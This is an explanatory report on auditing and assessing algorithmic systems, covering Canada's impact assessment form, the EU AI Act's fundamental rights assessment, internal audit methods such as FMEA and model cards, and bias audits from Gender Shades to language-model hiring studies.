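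*Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* found a different weakness in a completed Canadian assessment of a tool that reads employee reviews. The form asked yes-or-no questions such as "Are the stakes of the decision very high?" and left no room to elaborate. It asked only what general type of training data the system used and whether the department had documented processes for handling unexpected effects. A reader could learn that such a process existed, but not what in the design might cause harm. The June 2025 update partly addressed this with more detailed questions and more space to explain impacts and mitigation.

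### Whether departments complete the form

Departments were slow to start. Research Money's early report *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* found that only one assessment had come in, from the Treasury Board itself, and that National Defence was not doing one. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a US-based research group, counted 22 assessments that departments had published by August 2024, and warned that the scores can mislead.

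World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that nearly half of the published assessments came from the immigration department. In IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), the government's answer to a written question from a member of Parliament, the department reported that nobody had found it in breach of the directive and that it had a perfect score for compliance in the latest review of how departments manage themselves. This is the department's own account, and following the procedure doesn't guarantee that its answers about risk were right.

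In November 2025, the government released its first public register of AI systems. Das and Ahmed (2026) analysed all 409 entries and argue that such registers help determine what officials have to account for, rather than neutrally recording what government does. A meaningful compliance rate would require a list of the systems that the directive covers. Dividing the 22 assessments by the 409 systems would not give one, because the counts are more than a year apart and the register also includes systems that don't need an assessment.

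For the third review of the directive, officials consulted more than 30 stakeholder groups in 2022. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a discussion document for those consultations, listed peer review, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges and risks. The April 2023 amendments required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before launch. They also extended the directive to internal government services, and the form gained questions about the reasons for automation and the effects on people with disabilities.

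The fourth review led to the 2025 update, which also strengthened the responsibility of senior officials and the rules on testing and monitoring. The World Privacy Forum found that IT departments often ran the early assessments. The current instructions instead recommend that a team with expertise in the service, its clients, the data and the design fill in the form.

These reviews show that the government has kept revising the form in response to criticism, but they are weaker evidence that the scores are accurate. A direct test of accuracy would compare what happened to people affected by systems at different levels, and check whether the higher-scoring systems would have done more harm without their extra safeguards.

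### The EU's unscored assessment

Article 27 of the EU's AI Act requires deployers, the organisations that use a system, to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. The assessment describes risks in words, not as a score. RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* reproduces the amended article.

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must do the assessment if they use a system that the Act classes as high-risk because of its purpose. Annex III lists these purposes, which include employment, education and law enforcement. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. Any deployer, public or private, must also do the assessment for certain systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or set prices for life and health insurance.

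An assessment has six required parts. The right-hand column applies them to a score like Allegheny's as an illustration:

| Required content | What a deployer might write for a hotline score |
|---|---|
| The process in which it will use the system | A screener sees the score while deciding whether to recommend an investigation |
| How long and how often it will use the system | For every eligible report, over a stated number of years |
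| The people and groups likely to be affected | Children, parents and other adults named in reports |
| The specific risks of harm to them | Needless investigations, or a child left in danger after a low score |
| How people will oversee the system | Screeners can depart from the score, and supervisors review their decisions |
| What it will do if a risk materialises | Named staff correct errors, and families can complain |

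The fourth part must draw on information from the system's provider, since a deployer may not know how the software works. The deployer must update any of the six parts that becomes out of date. In similar cases, a deployer can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one by the provider. This saves work, but a description of one city's families may not fit another's.

An Article 27 assessment has no score, so there are no weights to dispute and no threshold to reach. A deployer can describe a rare but devastating harm without a total obscuring it. But Article 27 doesn't say how serious a risk has to be before the deployer must add a safeguard or abandon the system, whereas a bad score in Canada brings specific duties. The EU deployer sends its results to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for these systems, but a vague answer is harder to spot than an arithmetic error.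 Article 27 itself doesn't require the deployer to publish the assessment.

The two approaches may become more alike in practice. The European Commission's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template, including an automated tool, to simplify the work. If the template consists mostly of tick-boxes, it could have the same problem that critics found in Canada's early form.

The European assessment resembles the older data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. An organisation must carry one out before it handles personal data in a way that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. In it, the organisation describes the planned processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to address them.

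Many AI systems will need both assessments, so the amended Article 27 lets deployers refer to the data protection assessment or copy in the relevant parts. In its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, welcomes the fact that the fundamental rights assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it, but warns that cross-references could become a shortcut that narrows the assessment to data protection risks. For a hotline score, a privacy officer might ask whether the county may combine health and welfare records, yet miss that families could start avoiding public services. The law on data protection assessments does cover rights other than privacy, so the risk comes more from how organisations carry them out than from the legal text.

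These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, partly because technical standards and official guidance were late, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), moves the date to 2 December 2027 for the systems Article 27 covers. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

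For now, the evidence on how such assessments work comes from voluntary use and pilots. The Government of the Netherlands (2024) piloted a similar assessment, covering fundamental rights and algorithms. The pilot report recommended wider use and a community where government bodies, especially municipalities that use the same algorithm, could share what they learn. It also recommended clarifying how the assessment relates to the other risk and compliance checks that public bodies must complete.

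## Auditing a system inside the company before launch

Canada's questionnaire records what officials believe about their own system. Internal auditors check such beliefs by reading the system's documents, interviewing the people building it and trying to make it fail. Raji and colleagues divide this work into five stages (Scoping, Mapping, Artifact Collection, Testing and Reflection) and call the procedure SMACTR. An artifact is a document that the audit produces or collects.

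Raji and colleagues imagine a consulting firm, Company X, whose declared principles are transparency, fairness, safety, accountability and privacy. The firm tries the audit procedure on requests from two clients. Happy-Go-Lucky, Inc., which runs photo booths, wants a camera that takes a picture when customers smile. The other client wants a tool to screen for child abuse, much like the Allegheny hotline score.

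| Stage | What goes in | Who does the work | Documents that come out | Decision they inform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The client's requirements and the company's principles | Auditors and an ethics review board | Ethical review, social impact assessment | Which possible harms to investigate |
| Mapping | Interviews and records of earlier versions | Auditors, with help from engineers and managers | Stakeholder map, system map, interview findings, first FMEA | Which failures to test first |
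| Artifact Collection | Documents about the data and model | The product team supplies them and auditors check them | Audit checklist, model cards, datasheets | Whether testing can begin |
| Testing | The system and the ranked failures | Auditors | Test results, ethical risk chart | Which risks need action most |
| Reflection | Everything so far | Auditors and engineers | Remediation plan, design history file, summary report | Whether to launch, change or stop |

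Raji and colleagues call the process "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", which is not how most companies develop AI.

### Scoping and mapping

During Scoping, the auditors write down the system's intended uses and look for similar products inside the company, at competitors and in neighbouring industries. They do little work on the system itself at this stage. Their social impact assessment describes how the system could affect people's health, communities, rights and ways of life, and how severe those effects would be in this setting. The ethics board uses this assessment to judge whether the project fits the company's principles. Raji and colleagues want independent experts and members of marginalised groups to take part, because developers may not notice their own assumptions. They also suggest asking reviewers, after a first judgement, whether they might later regret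 it.

The auditors expect the photo booth, at worst, to annoy some customers and exclude others. The child-abuse tool could contribute to a death or the break-up of a family, and the client still has many options for how to fit the model into the agency's work. The auditors therefore know before any test that the child-abuse tool needs more scrutiny.

In the mapping stage, the auditors record who is responsible for what, trace how the team develops the product and list the models inside it, still without running any tests. They also interview engineers and managers, because choosing a performance measure can involve an unstated value judgment. For example, if a team tunes a tool for detecting child abuse to raise fewer false alarms, the tool will usually miss more children in danger. Somebody has to decide which error is worse, and the auditors can use the interviews to record that decision.

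At this stage the auditors find that the photo booth could fail autistic customers, people from cultures with different norms about smiling, and anyone who wants a serious portrait. For the child-abuse tool, false alarms and missed cases both immediately threaten the safety principle.

### Ranking the ways a system could fail

The auditors begin an FMEA during Mapping so that they know what to test first. According to the *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022), the method first appeared in a US military procedure in 1949, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

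Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, set out the steps. A team lists what each part of a system has to do and how it could fail. For each failure, the team describes the effect and scores its severity, then identifies the cause and scores how likely it is to occur. Next, it considers which controls would reveal the failure and scores those too. Each score runs from 1 to 10, and the team multiplies the three to get a risk priority number:

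Risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detectability

The team then works out remedies, starting with the highest numbers. The formula only makes sense if a detectability score of 10 means that the failure is hardest to detect. Rismani and colleagues reverse the scale, which would give higher priority to failures that are easier to detect. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) avoids the problem by scoring "lack of detectability". Its scale runs from a chance below 1 in 10,000 that a failure goes unnoticed to a chance above 1 in 5.

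Here is a small FMEA for a child-abuse screening tool, with failures and scores invented for illustration:

| Possible failure | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty data link gives a low score to a child in grave danger | Nobody visits, and the child dies | 10 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| The tool opens two files for one report | Staff read the same records twice | 3 | 5 | 5 | 75 |
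| Scores are less accurate for families with few records | Screeners misjudge some of these families | 7 | 4 | 8 | 224 |

The inaccurate scores rank first largely because staff would struggle to notice them. *Towards quality management of artificial intelligence systems for medical applications*, the published version of the medical work, reports a similar result. A hardware failure in a clinical AI system scores 5 and improper input scores 30, but a model that isn't robust scores 240, partly because it gets the maximum 10 for detectability, where a higher number means harder to detect.

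The other two rows show a flaw in the formula. The duplicate file, a nuisance, scores 75 and ranks above the child's death, which scores 60. Because the formula multiplies the scores, moderate scores for frequency and detectability can outweigh a catastrophic severity score. The scores are also only ranks, so a severity of 10 isn't measurably twice as bad as a severity of 5, and the product isn't an amount of harm.

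Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, call the priority number arbitrary. They advise auditors to use it only to rank risks, never to measure safety or decide whether a risk is acceptable. Even the ranking can mislead, as the duplicate file shows. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to name in advance any outcome so severe that it should never occur, such as surgery on the wrong limb. A team could put failures with such outcomes at the top of its list, whatever their priority numbers.

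An FMEA also depends on experts' judgement. The team examines a system's parts one by one, so it can miss failures caused by how the parts interact.

### Model cards, datasheets and a swapped figure

Before testing, the auditors use a checklist to see whether the product team has written all the documents it should have. If any are missing, the auditors can require the team to write them or can write them themselves.

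The two most important kinds of document are model cards and datasheets. A model card describes how developers built a trained model, what they intend it for and how it behaves for different groups of people. A datasheet describes a dataset, including how people collected the data and whether anyone reviewed the ethics of doing so. The name comes from electronics, where a datasheet gives a component's operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses.

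In the photo booth's model card, the auditors note that someone could misuse the smile detector by treating a smile as proof of happiness. The datasheet covers CelebA, the face-image dataset used for the detector. Women make up 58.1% of the dataset, and 77.8% of the people in it are 45 or younger.

Raji and colleagues also report that 14.2% of the people are lighter-skinned and 85.8% darker-skinned, but their source, *Diversity in Faces* (2019), gives the reverse. The audit later recommends adding more images of under-represented groups, so an engineer who relied on the swapped figures would add lighter-skinned faces and make the imbalance worse.

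Raji and colleagues filled in sample documents only for the photo booth. For the child-abuse tool, a datasheet would have to record which families appear in the agency's files and which don't. A model card would have to state exactly what the model predicts, such as a child's removal from home in Allegheny's case.

Documentation for an AI system is only as reliable as the figures developers enter. *SMART*, a documentation scheme for clinical AI, has fields for performance figures, but nobody independently confirms each one. Internal auditors are well placed to do this because they can run the model themselves.

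### Trying to make the system fail

In the Testing stage, the auditors choose inputs to try to provoke the highest-ranked failures. For the photo booth, they might use images designed to confuse the smile detector. For the child-abuse tool, they would have it score a varied set of invented profiles. They could then change details that tend to go with race or poverty and see whether the scores change.

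In the example, the smile detector works less well for some under-represented groups, which threatens the fairness principle. Both projects also put privacy at risk, since one uses children's records and the other uses faces, which are biometric data. Raji and colleagues give no error rates because neither system exists.

The auditors then enter each risk in an ethical risk chart and rate it high, mid or low based on its likelihood and severity. They estimate likelihood from how often the failure occurred in their tests and take severity from the social impact assessment and the interviews.

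The chart leaves out detectability, which reverses the order of the two failures in the FMEA above. The child's death would score 10 × 2 = 20 and the duplicate file 3 × 5 = 15. Three broad ratings also suit rough judgements better than a number between 1 and 1,000. But Raji and colleagues don't specify which combinations count as "mid", so two teams could rate the same rare catastrophe differently. A team that ignores detectability may also underrate faults that nobody notices for months. The estimates of likelihood are weak too, because testers go looking for failures, and the rate at which they find them is a poor guide to how often customers will meet them.

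### Why one project goes ahead

In the Reflection stage, the auditors compare the test results with the company's principles and update the FMEA. They and the engineers write a plan to reduce the remaining risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The auditors collect the audit's documents in a design history file, which should let a later reader reconstruct the main decisions, and summarise the audit in a report. The audit informs the decision to launch, but the auditors don't make that decision.

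Happy-Go-Lucky's project needs several changes before Company X could approve it. The engineers could retrain the detector on more varied faces and treat a smile as a pose that suits a photograph, not as a sign of emotion. The automatic trigger would be off unless the customer turned it on, and the booth would display a notice about how the company stores face data.

The decision about the child-abuse tool is harder, and Raji and colleagues say Company X may delay or cancel the tool. The company would first have to look further into the project's ethics and whether its team could complete the remediation plan.

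The two cases differ most in the harm the systems could still do after the repairs. If the new smile detector still misses someone's smile, the customer loses a few seconds and can turn the trigger off. A family can't opt out of a hotline score so easily. More training data might reduce both kinds of error in the child-abuse tool, but the remaining errors could still separate a family or lead to a child's death. Company X also has little control over how the agency's staff use the score.

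However, the example contains no comparison with what the agency does now. Screeners who work without a score also make mistakes, and Rittenhouse and colleagues found that racial disparities fell after Allegheny introduced its tool. If Company X cancels the project, the agency's existing errors continue, so auditors who look only at the new system's errors can't tell whether cancelling is safer. In medicine, Liu and colleagues suggest comparing a system's errors with known human error rates where these exist.

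### What came from older industries

Raji and colleagues took the FMEA from aerospace, where a critical system is allowed to fail at most once in a billion hours of use. They also took checklists, but warned that yes-or-no questions encourage box-ticking, a complaint similar to one critics made about Canada's form. Finally, they borrowed traceability, the ability to follow each requirement from its source to the part of the design that meets it. This is difficult with machine learning because engineers often can't explain what a model's internal weights mean, let alone which requirement they help meet.

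The design history file comes from the medical device industry. US law requires manufacturers to follow documented design procedures, and their files include a risk analysis that they must update as they discover new risks. A device's intended use determines how strict the controls are. A tongue depressor is in the lowest risk class and a deep brain implant in the highest. Similarly, the same image-recognition algorithm could need very different audits depending on whether it looks for cats or tumours.

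The auditor's wide access to people and records comes from finance, as does the practice of interviewing staff about how they actually work. Internal auditors in many industries also ask product teams what could go wrong at each step and keep a register of the answers.

These methods come from industries where development is slower, better documented and often overseen by a regulator. AI teams change their products quickly. A model's results also depend on all its training data together, so a change that helps one group can alter the results for another. Auditors may therefore have to repeat their tests after each fix.

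### The framework in hospitals

Liu and colleagues adapted the five stages for medicine in 2022. In their version, auditors focus more on patient safety and fair access to care than on a company's principles, and either hospital staff or developers can carry out the audit. A hospital usually can't retrain a model it has bought, but it can add human checks, stop using the model for certain patients or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues warn that excluding some patients could leave them with worse care than everyone else.

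Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, applied the adapted framework to a model that detects hip fractures in X-rays. They had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia and tested it on 400 others, half of which showed a fracture. The model's area under the curve, a standard measure of accuracy, was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. This means the model had a 99.4% chance of giving a randomly chosen fracture a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy hip. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

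For the audit, a radiologist examined all ten errors and noticed that several involved abnormal bones or joints. The researchers then searched the 400 images and found six that showed either Paget's disease, which distorts bone, or a severely deformed hip joint. The model had got half of them wrong. It had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a doctor would consider obvious. The researchers had planned to compare results by age, sex and type of fracture, but these comparisons revealed nothing as striking. The researchers had no data on race.

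Three errors in six cases is weak evidence. An exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 12% to 88%, and the researchers chose this group after seeing the errors, which tends to exaggerate the rate. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues treat the finding as something to investigate further. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring such cases and, if the problem is confirmed, excluding them from the model's intended use.

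The auditors ran a full FMEA and scored severity and occurrence from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant possible injury or death, and an occurrence of 4 meant the failure would happen several times a day. They left out detectability because hospital staff would struggle to notice most failures, so nearly every risk would have received the same score.

A separate part of the study found a more serious problem. On 81 images from Stanford University Medical Center in California, the model's area under the curve was still 0.980, but with the cut-off chosen in Adelaide, it detected only 75.0% of fractures, down from 95.5%. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues concluded that this would make the model unusable at the new hospital unless someone chose a new cut-off. This result came from a conventional test on outside data, and an audit that used only the developers' own images would have missed it.

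Lauren Oakden-Rayner, who carried out the audit, had helped develop the model, so the study is close to an internal audit. She and her colleagues still published the model's faults, but they were university researchers with no commercial interests to declare. The study therefore doesn't show what auditors would do if their findings threatened their employer's product. The model was not yet in clinical use, so nobody could observe whether the audit protected patients.

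Kale, Liu and Denniston (2022), in *The Medical Algorithmic Audit*, planned a study closer to that question. They proposed to audit DERM, a tool that a hospital trust in Birmingham, England, was already using to sort patients with suspected skin cancer, and to interview staff about whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems. The paper is a protocol and has no results.

Narrower checks can also find problems before a hospital adopts a model. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* describes audits of two models that a health system was considering for advance care planning, in which doctors and patients discuss future treatment. The auditors asked clinicians to judge patients independently and compared their answers with the models' predictions. In every setting, clinicians agreed with at least 76% of the cases that a model flagged.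 One model tended to miss a larger share of suitable patients among Hispanic or Latino men whose recorded race was "Other".

Evidence from technology companies is mostly opinion. Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies about their first impressions of FMEA and another safety method. They thought the methods could give their work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. Rismani and colleagues also cite an earlier study of eight interviews by Martelaro and colleagues, which found that teams had little incentive to do such analysis and underestimated the effort it takes. Neither study tested whether the methods made products safer.

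### Whose interests and what threshold

The auditors work for Company X, which would earn money from the child-abuse screening tool. Raji and colleagues hope that a fixed, documented procedure will make the results more credible. They point to surveys of tax compliance, in which a fixed and vetted audit method helped persuade companies to accept the findings and pay what they owed. A written record also makes it harder to deny later that someone gave a warning. But the procedure doesn't require the company to publish the audit report, and the auditors can't block a launch.

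Outsiders can't easily repeat an internal audit. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), an audit of the social media platform based on a partial release of its code, lists dead ends where internal auditors could have asked an engineer or read a document.

Raji and colleagues also leave open how a company should choose which systems to audit and, more importantly, how much risk is acceptable. Suppose the retrained photo booth recognises 97% of smiles in one group and 92% in another. The engineers will want to know whether that five-percentage-point gap is small enough. Raji and colleagues raise this question and note that safety engineers usually set a maximum level of risk they will tolerate. They say similar standards could be developed for ethical risks, but they don't propose any.

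Liu and colleagues suggest that hospitals, developers and others agree in advance on a minimum level of performance, and immediately stop using a system that falls below it. Agreeing early makes it harder for a team to set the minimum at whatever figure its system happens to reach. The people involved still have to choose the level, which for a child-abuse tool would mean deciding how many needless investigations to accept to find one more child in danger.

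## Testing whether groups are treated differently

A bias audit uses an experiment to measure the gap between two groups, which has to be done before anyone can decide whether the gap is acceptable. For example, to test the hypothesis that hiring software gives lower scores to résumés with a woman's name, an auditor chooses inputs that could disprove it, records the outputs and compares them between groups. The auditor needs only black-box access, the ability to send inputs and see outputs.

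The inputs determine what the auditor can conclude. If many pairs of invented résumés differ only in the name, and the scores differ consistently, the name is the cause. Real applicants also differ in experience and education, so a gap between men and women in a company's records could have several causes. But only those records show what happened to the people who applied.

### Ways to collect the outputs

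In a scraping audit, a researcher writes a program that sends many requests to a website or programming interface and saves the responses. The researcher controls every request, but if the owner allows too few, the audit can miss small gaps between groups. The responses may also differ from what the system shows a person with years of browsing history. Scraping can breach a site's terms of service, but the Ada Lovelace Institute notes that US district court rulings have allowed researchers to use scraping to test for discrimination.

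A "sock puppet" audit uses fake accounts. For example, an auditor could give two accounts the same browsing history but different stated genders. If the accounts consistently get different job adverts, the stated gender is the likely reason. The method's weakness is that real people may not behave like the fake accounts.

Using volunteers avoids that problem. In the institute's example, Who Targets Me, volunteers install a browser extension that records the political adverts they see. The records can show that women and men in the sample saw different adverts, but it is harder to say why, because the volunteers differ in many ways besides gender. They may also not be typical of users in general.

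*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of systems in public use. Of these, 21 mainly concerned discrimination and 29 concerned distortion, such as search results that favour certain news outlets. Bandy called for more work on people who belong to two disadvantaged groups at once, the subject of the field's best-known audit.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It first examined two existing collections of faces, in which 79.6% and 86.2% of the people had lighter skin. Software could therefore do badly on darker faces and still score well overall.

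They built a more balanced collection from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They labelled skin type instead of race, because racial categories vary between countries and each covers many skin tones. They used a six-point scale, which they divided into lighter (I to III) and darker (IV to VI), and a dermatologist made the final decision on each label. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

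| Group | Share of portraits | Microsoft errors | Face++ errors | IBM errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

IBM's software misclassified about one in three darker-skinned women and almost no lighter-skinned men. Testing by gender or skin color alone would have understated the problem, since the error rate was 20.3% for all women and 22.4% for all darker-skinned people. Testing on the older collections would have hidden more of it. In one of them, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women. If IBM's error rates for the four groups had been the same there, its overall error rate would have been about 5% instead of 12.1%.

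Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would be the share of the software's "female" or "male" answers that were wrong. The paper's totals instead fit the share of each group that the software misclassified, so the error rates in the table above are best read that way.

Image quality is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South African portraits, which were about as sharp as the European ones. Microsoft's software misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this group and made no other errors. This doesn't prove that skin colour itself confused the software. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes or ways of presenting gender. The companies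 released new versions with smaller gaps within about a year.

### The impact ratio and sampling error

Gender Shades checked the software's output against a label for each face. Auditors of hiring software have no correct answers to check against, so they usually compare how often it selects each group. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants who are selected, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from US employment guidelines, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning of possible discrimination.

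The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission may rescind the guidelines. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has asked the White House to review a proposal to do so. The National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

Suppose software selects 300 of 1,000 men and 48 of 200 women. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.30 = 0.80, exactly on the threshold. If the software selected one fewer woman, the ratio would be 0.78 and it would fail the test.

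To see how far chance could have moved the ratio, an auditor can treat the applicants as a sample and work with the ratio's logarithm. Its standard error is

√[(1 − 0.30)/300 + (1 − 0.24)/48] ≈ 0.135

The auditor can go 1.96 standard errors either side of ln 0.80 and convert back to get an approximate 95% interval for the ratio of 0.61 to 1.04. The data are consistent both with no disparity and with software that selects women at about three-fifths of the rate for men. Ten times as many applicants with the same selection rates would narrow the interval to between 0.74 and 0.87. The auditor could then rule out equal selection rates, but still couldn't say whether the true ratio was above or below 0.80.

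Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that fixed thresholds cause false alarms in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. For example, if software has a 30% chance of selecting anyone, whatever their group, a group of 20 falls below four-fifths of that rate when four or fewer of its members are selected, which happens by chance about 24% of the time. If software selects 3,000 of 10,000 men and 2,500 of 10,000 women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.83, which passes a four-fifths threshold, although chance would almost never produce such a gap.

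*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), a paper included in Ferrara's thesis, replaces the threshold with one statistical test for large groups and another for small ones. The small-group test gives a range of plausible disparities, and the method can also show that a group is too small for any conclusion. This seems better than a pass or fail result, but a statistical test only helps to show whether a gap is real, and someone still has to decide how large a gap must be to matter.

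### Who is in the data

The ratio also depends on whose applications the auditor counts. Suppose the 1,200 applicants in the example came from two employers, each with 500 men and 100 women. Both employers select 150 men, but one selects 15 women and the other 33. Women's selection rate is half of men's at the first employer and slightly higher than men's at the second. Pooling the data gives a ratio of 0.80, which hides the size of the gap at the first employer.

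New York City's law on audits of hiring software, Local Law 144, lets auditors pool data from several employers, even if those employers hire for different types of job (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023). Pooling gives auditors more data, which makes their estimates more precise, but an employer can't assume that the average applies to its own applicants. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) draws on Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's work at an auditing company. They suspect, based on the population figures in some published audits, that the data did not come from New York.

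Missing answers can matter even more. Suppose another 100 applicants did not state their sex, and the software selected 30 of them. Women's selection rate would be 1.21 times men's if those 30 were all women and the other 70 were men, but 0.55 times men's if the 30 were all men and the 70 were women. The true ratio is probably well inside that range, but the auditor can't tell where without knowing who tends to skip the question. New York doesn't let auditors guess people's sex or race to fill the gaps, so they report the number of unknowns instead.

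The city also lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino object that this can exclude Native Americans and Pacific Islanders, among others. People of two or more races make up about 3% of New Yorkers in the census figures they cite, but the men and women in that group each fall below 2%. Splitting groups by both race and sex therefore lets auditors exclude more people, even though a similar split exposed the worst errors in Gender Shades. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want to abolish the 2% rule, but doing so would bring back the false alarms unless auditors reported an interval beside each ratio. Auditors would do better to publish the small groups' numbers with their uncertainty.

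### Scores and cut-offs

Some hiring software gives each applicant a score instead of a yes or no. For this software, New York's auditors calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compare those shares. In *Local Law 144*, Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) show that this comparison can miss large differences elsewhere in the distribution of scores.

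In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped distributions of scores with the same average, 50, but different spreads. Half of each group scores above 50, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1. If the standard deviations are 5 and 15, however, an employer who interviews only people who score above 60 would take about 25% of the widely spread group and 2% of the narrow group, a ratio of 0.09. A cut-off of 40 would instead disadvantage the widely spread group, since about 75% of it would pass, compared with 98% of the narrow group, a ratio of 0.76.

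Filippi and colleagues found milder cases in a recruitment company's data on 77,460 people. The company had trained ten models to score candidates from 0 to 100 and used 50 as its cut-off. In one model, the ratio for people of two or more ethnicities was 0.85 at the median but 0.75 at the company's cut-off. Across the ten models, the researchers made 20 comparisons by gender or ethnicity. In four of these, using the median instead of the real cut-off changed whether some group fell below 0.80. In three of the four, the disparity appeared only at the real cut-off. In the fourth, it appeared only at the median, for Asian candidates, whose ratio at the real cut-off was 0.91.

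The obvious remedy is to test the cut-off the employer uses. If the employer doesn't have one, Filippi and colleagues suggest averaging the ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which it reaches 0.80. For the people of two or more ethnicities, the average is 0.83, but the ratio reaches 0.80 at only 65% of cut-offs.

### Equal selection or equal errors

An auditor who knows which applicants were qualified can also compare the software's mistakes. Ferrara distinguishes statistical parity, which means equal selection rates, from equalized odds, which means equal error rates. To have equalized odds, software must select the same share of qualified people in every group, and also the same share of unqualified people. Suppose it selects 80% of the qualified and 10% of the unqualified:

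| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Qualified applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Qualified and selected | 40 | 16 |
| Unqualified but selected | 5 | 8 |
| **Total selected** | **45** | **24** |

The error rates are equal, but the impact ratio for Group B is 24 ÷ 45 = 0.53, far below four-fifths. To select 45 people from Group B, the software would have to accept at least 25 of that group's 80 unqualified applicants, or 31%, compared with 10% in Group A. If it instead selected only 24 people from Group A, it would reject more than half of that group's qualified applicants.

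Better software can't remove the conflict. If a share q of a group is qualified, and the software selects a share t of qualified people and f of unqualified people, the group's selection rate is qt + (1 − q)f. With the same t and f for both groups, their selection rates differ by

(q_A − q_B)(t − f)

This is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified people, or if t equals f, in which case the software is no better than a lottery at finding qualified people.

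An auditor therefore has to choose a measure and defend the choice. Equal error rates are a good test if the records of who was qualified are accurate. But employers rarely learn how rejected applicants would have performed, and past discrimination can distort the records. Allegheny's records have a similar weakness, since they show which children were removed from their homes, not which were harmed. The impact ratio doesn't need such records, but it can't show whether the software picked the right people.

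### Audits of language models

Auditors can give a language model the same résumé thousands of times under different names. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models this way. For each of 6,006 real US job postings, they made four pairs of invented candidates. The two candidates in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. They asked each model whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview.

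GPT-3.5, from 2023, gave the two candidates different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It favoured the White candidate in 953 of these and the Black candidate in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points across all pairs. A large field experiment with human employers had found a gap of 1.6 points. The 13 models released in 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one that favoured Black candidates, by up to 3.01 points. Most of the later models also favoured women, whereas GPT-3.5 favoured men. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal to changes in how developers train models to behave, but GPT-3.5 was the only 2023 model they tested, and it may not be typical of models from that year.

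*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites two other audits, both from 2025, with mixed results. Jiafu An and colleagues had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés, and it gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Karvonen and Marks found that models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points once the prompts contained realistic details, and that simple instructions to avoid bias did not prevent this.

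Keita and colleagues found an advantage for men in estimated pay. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés and asked five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, to estimate a salary while playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The male versions got higher estimates on average in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

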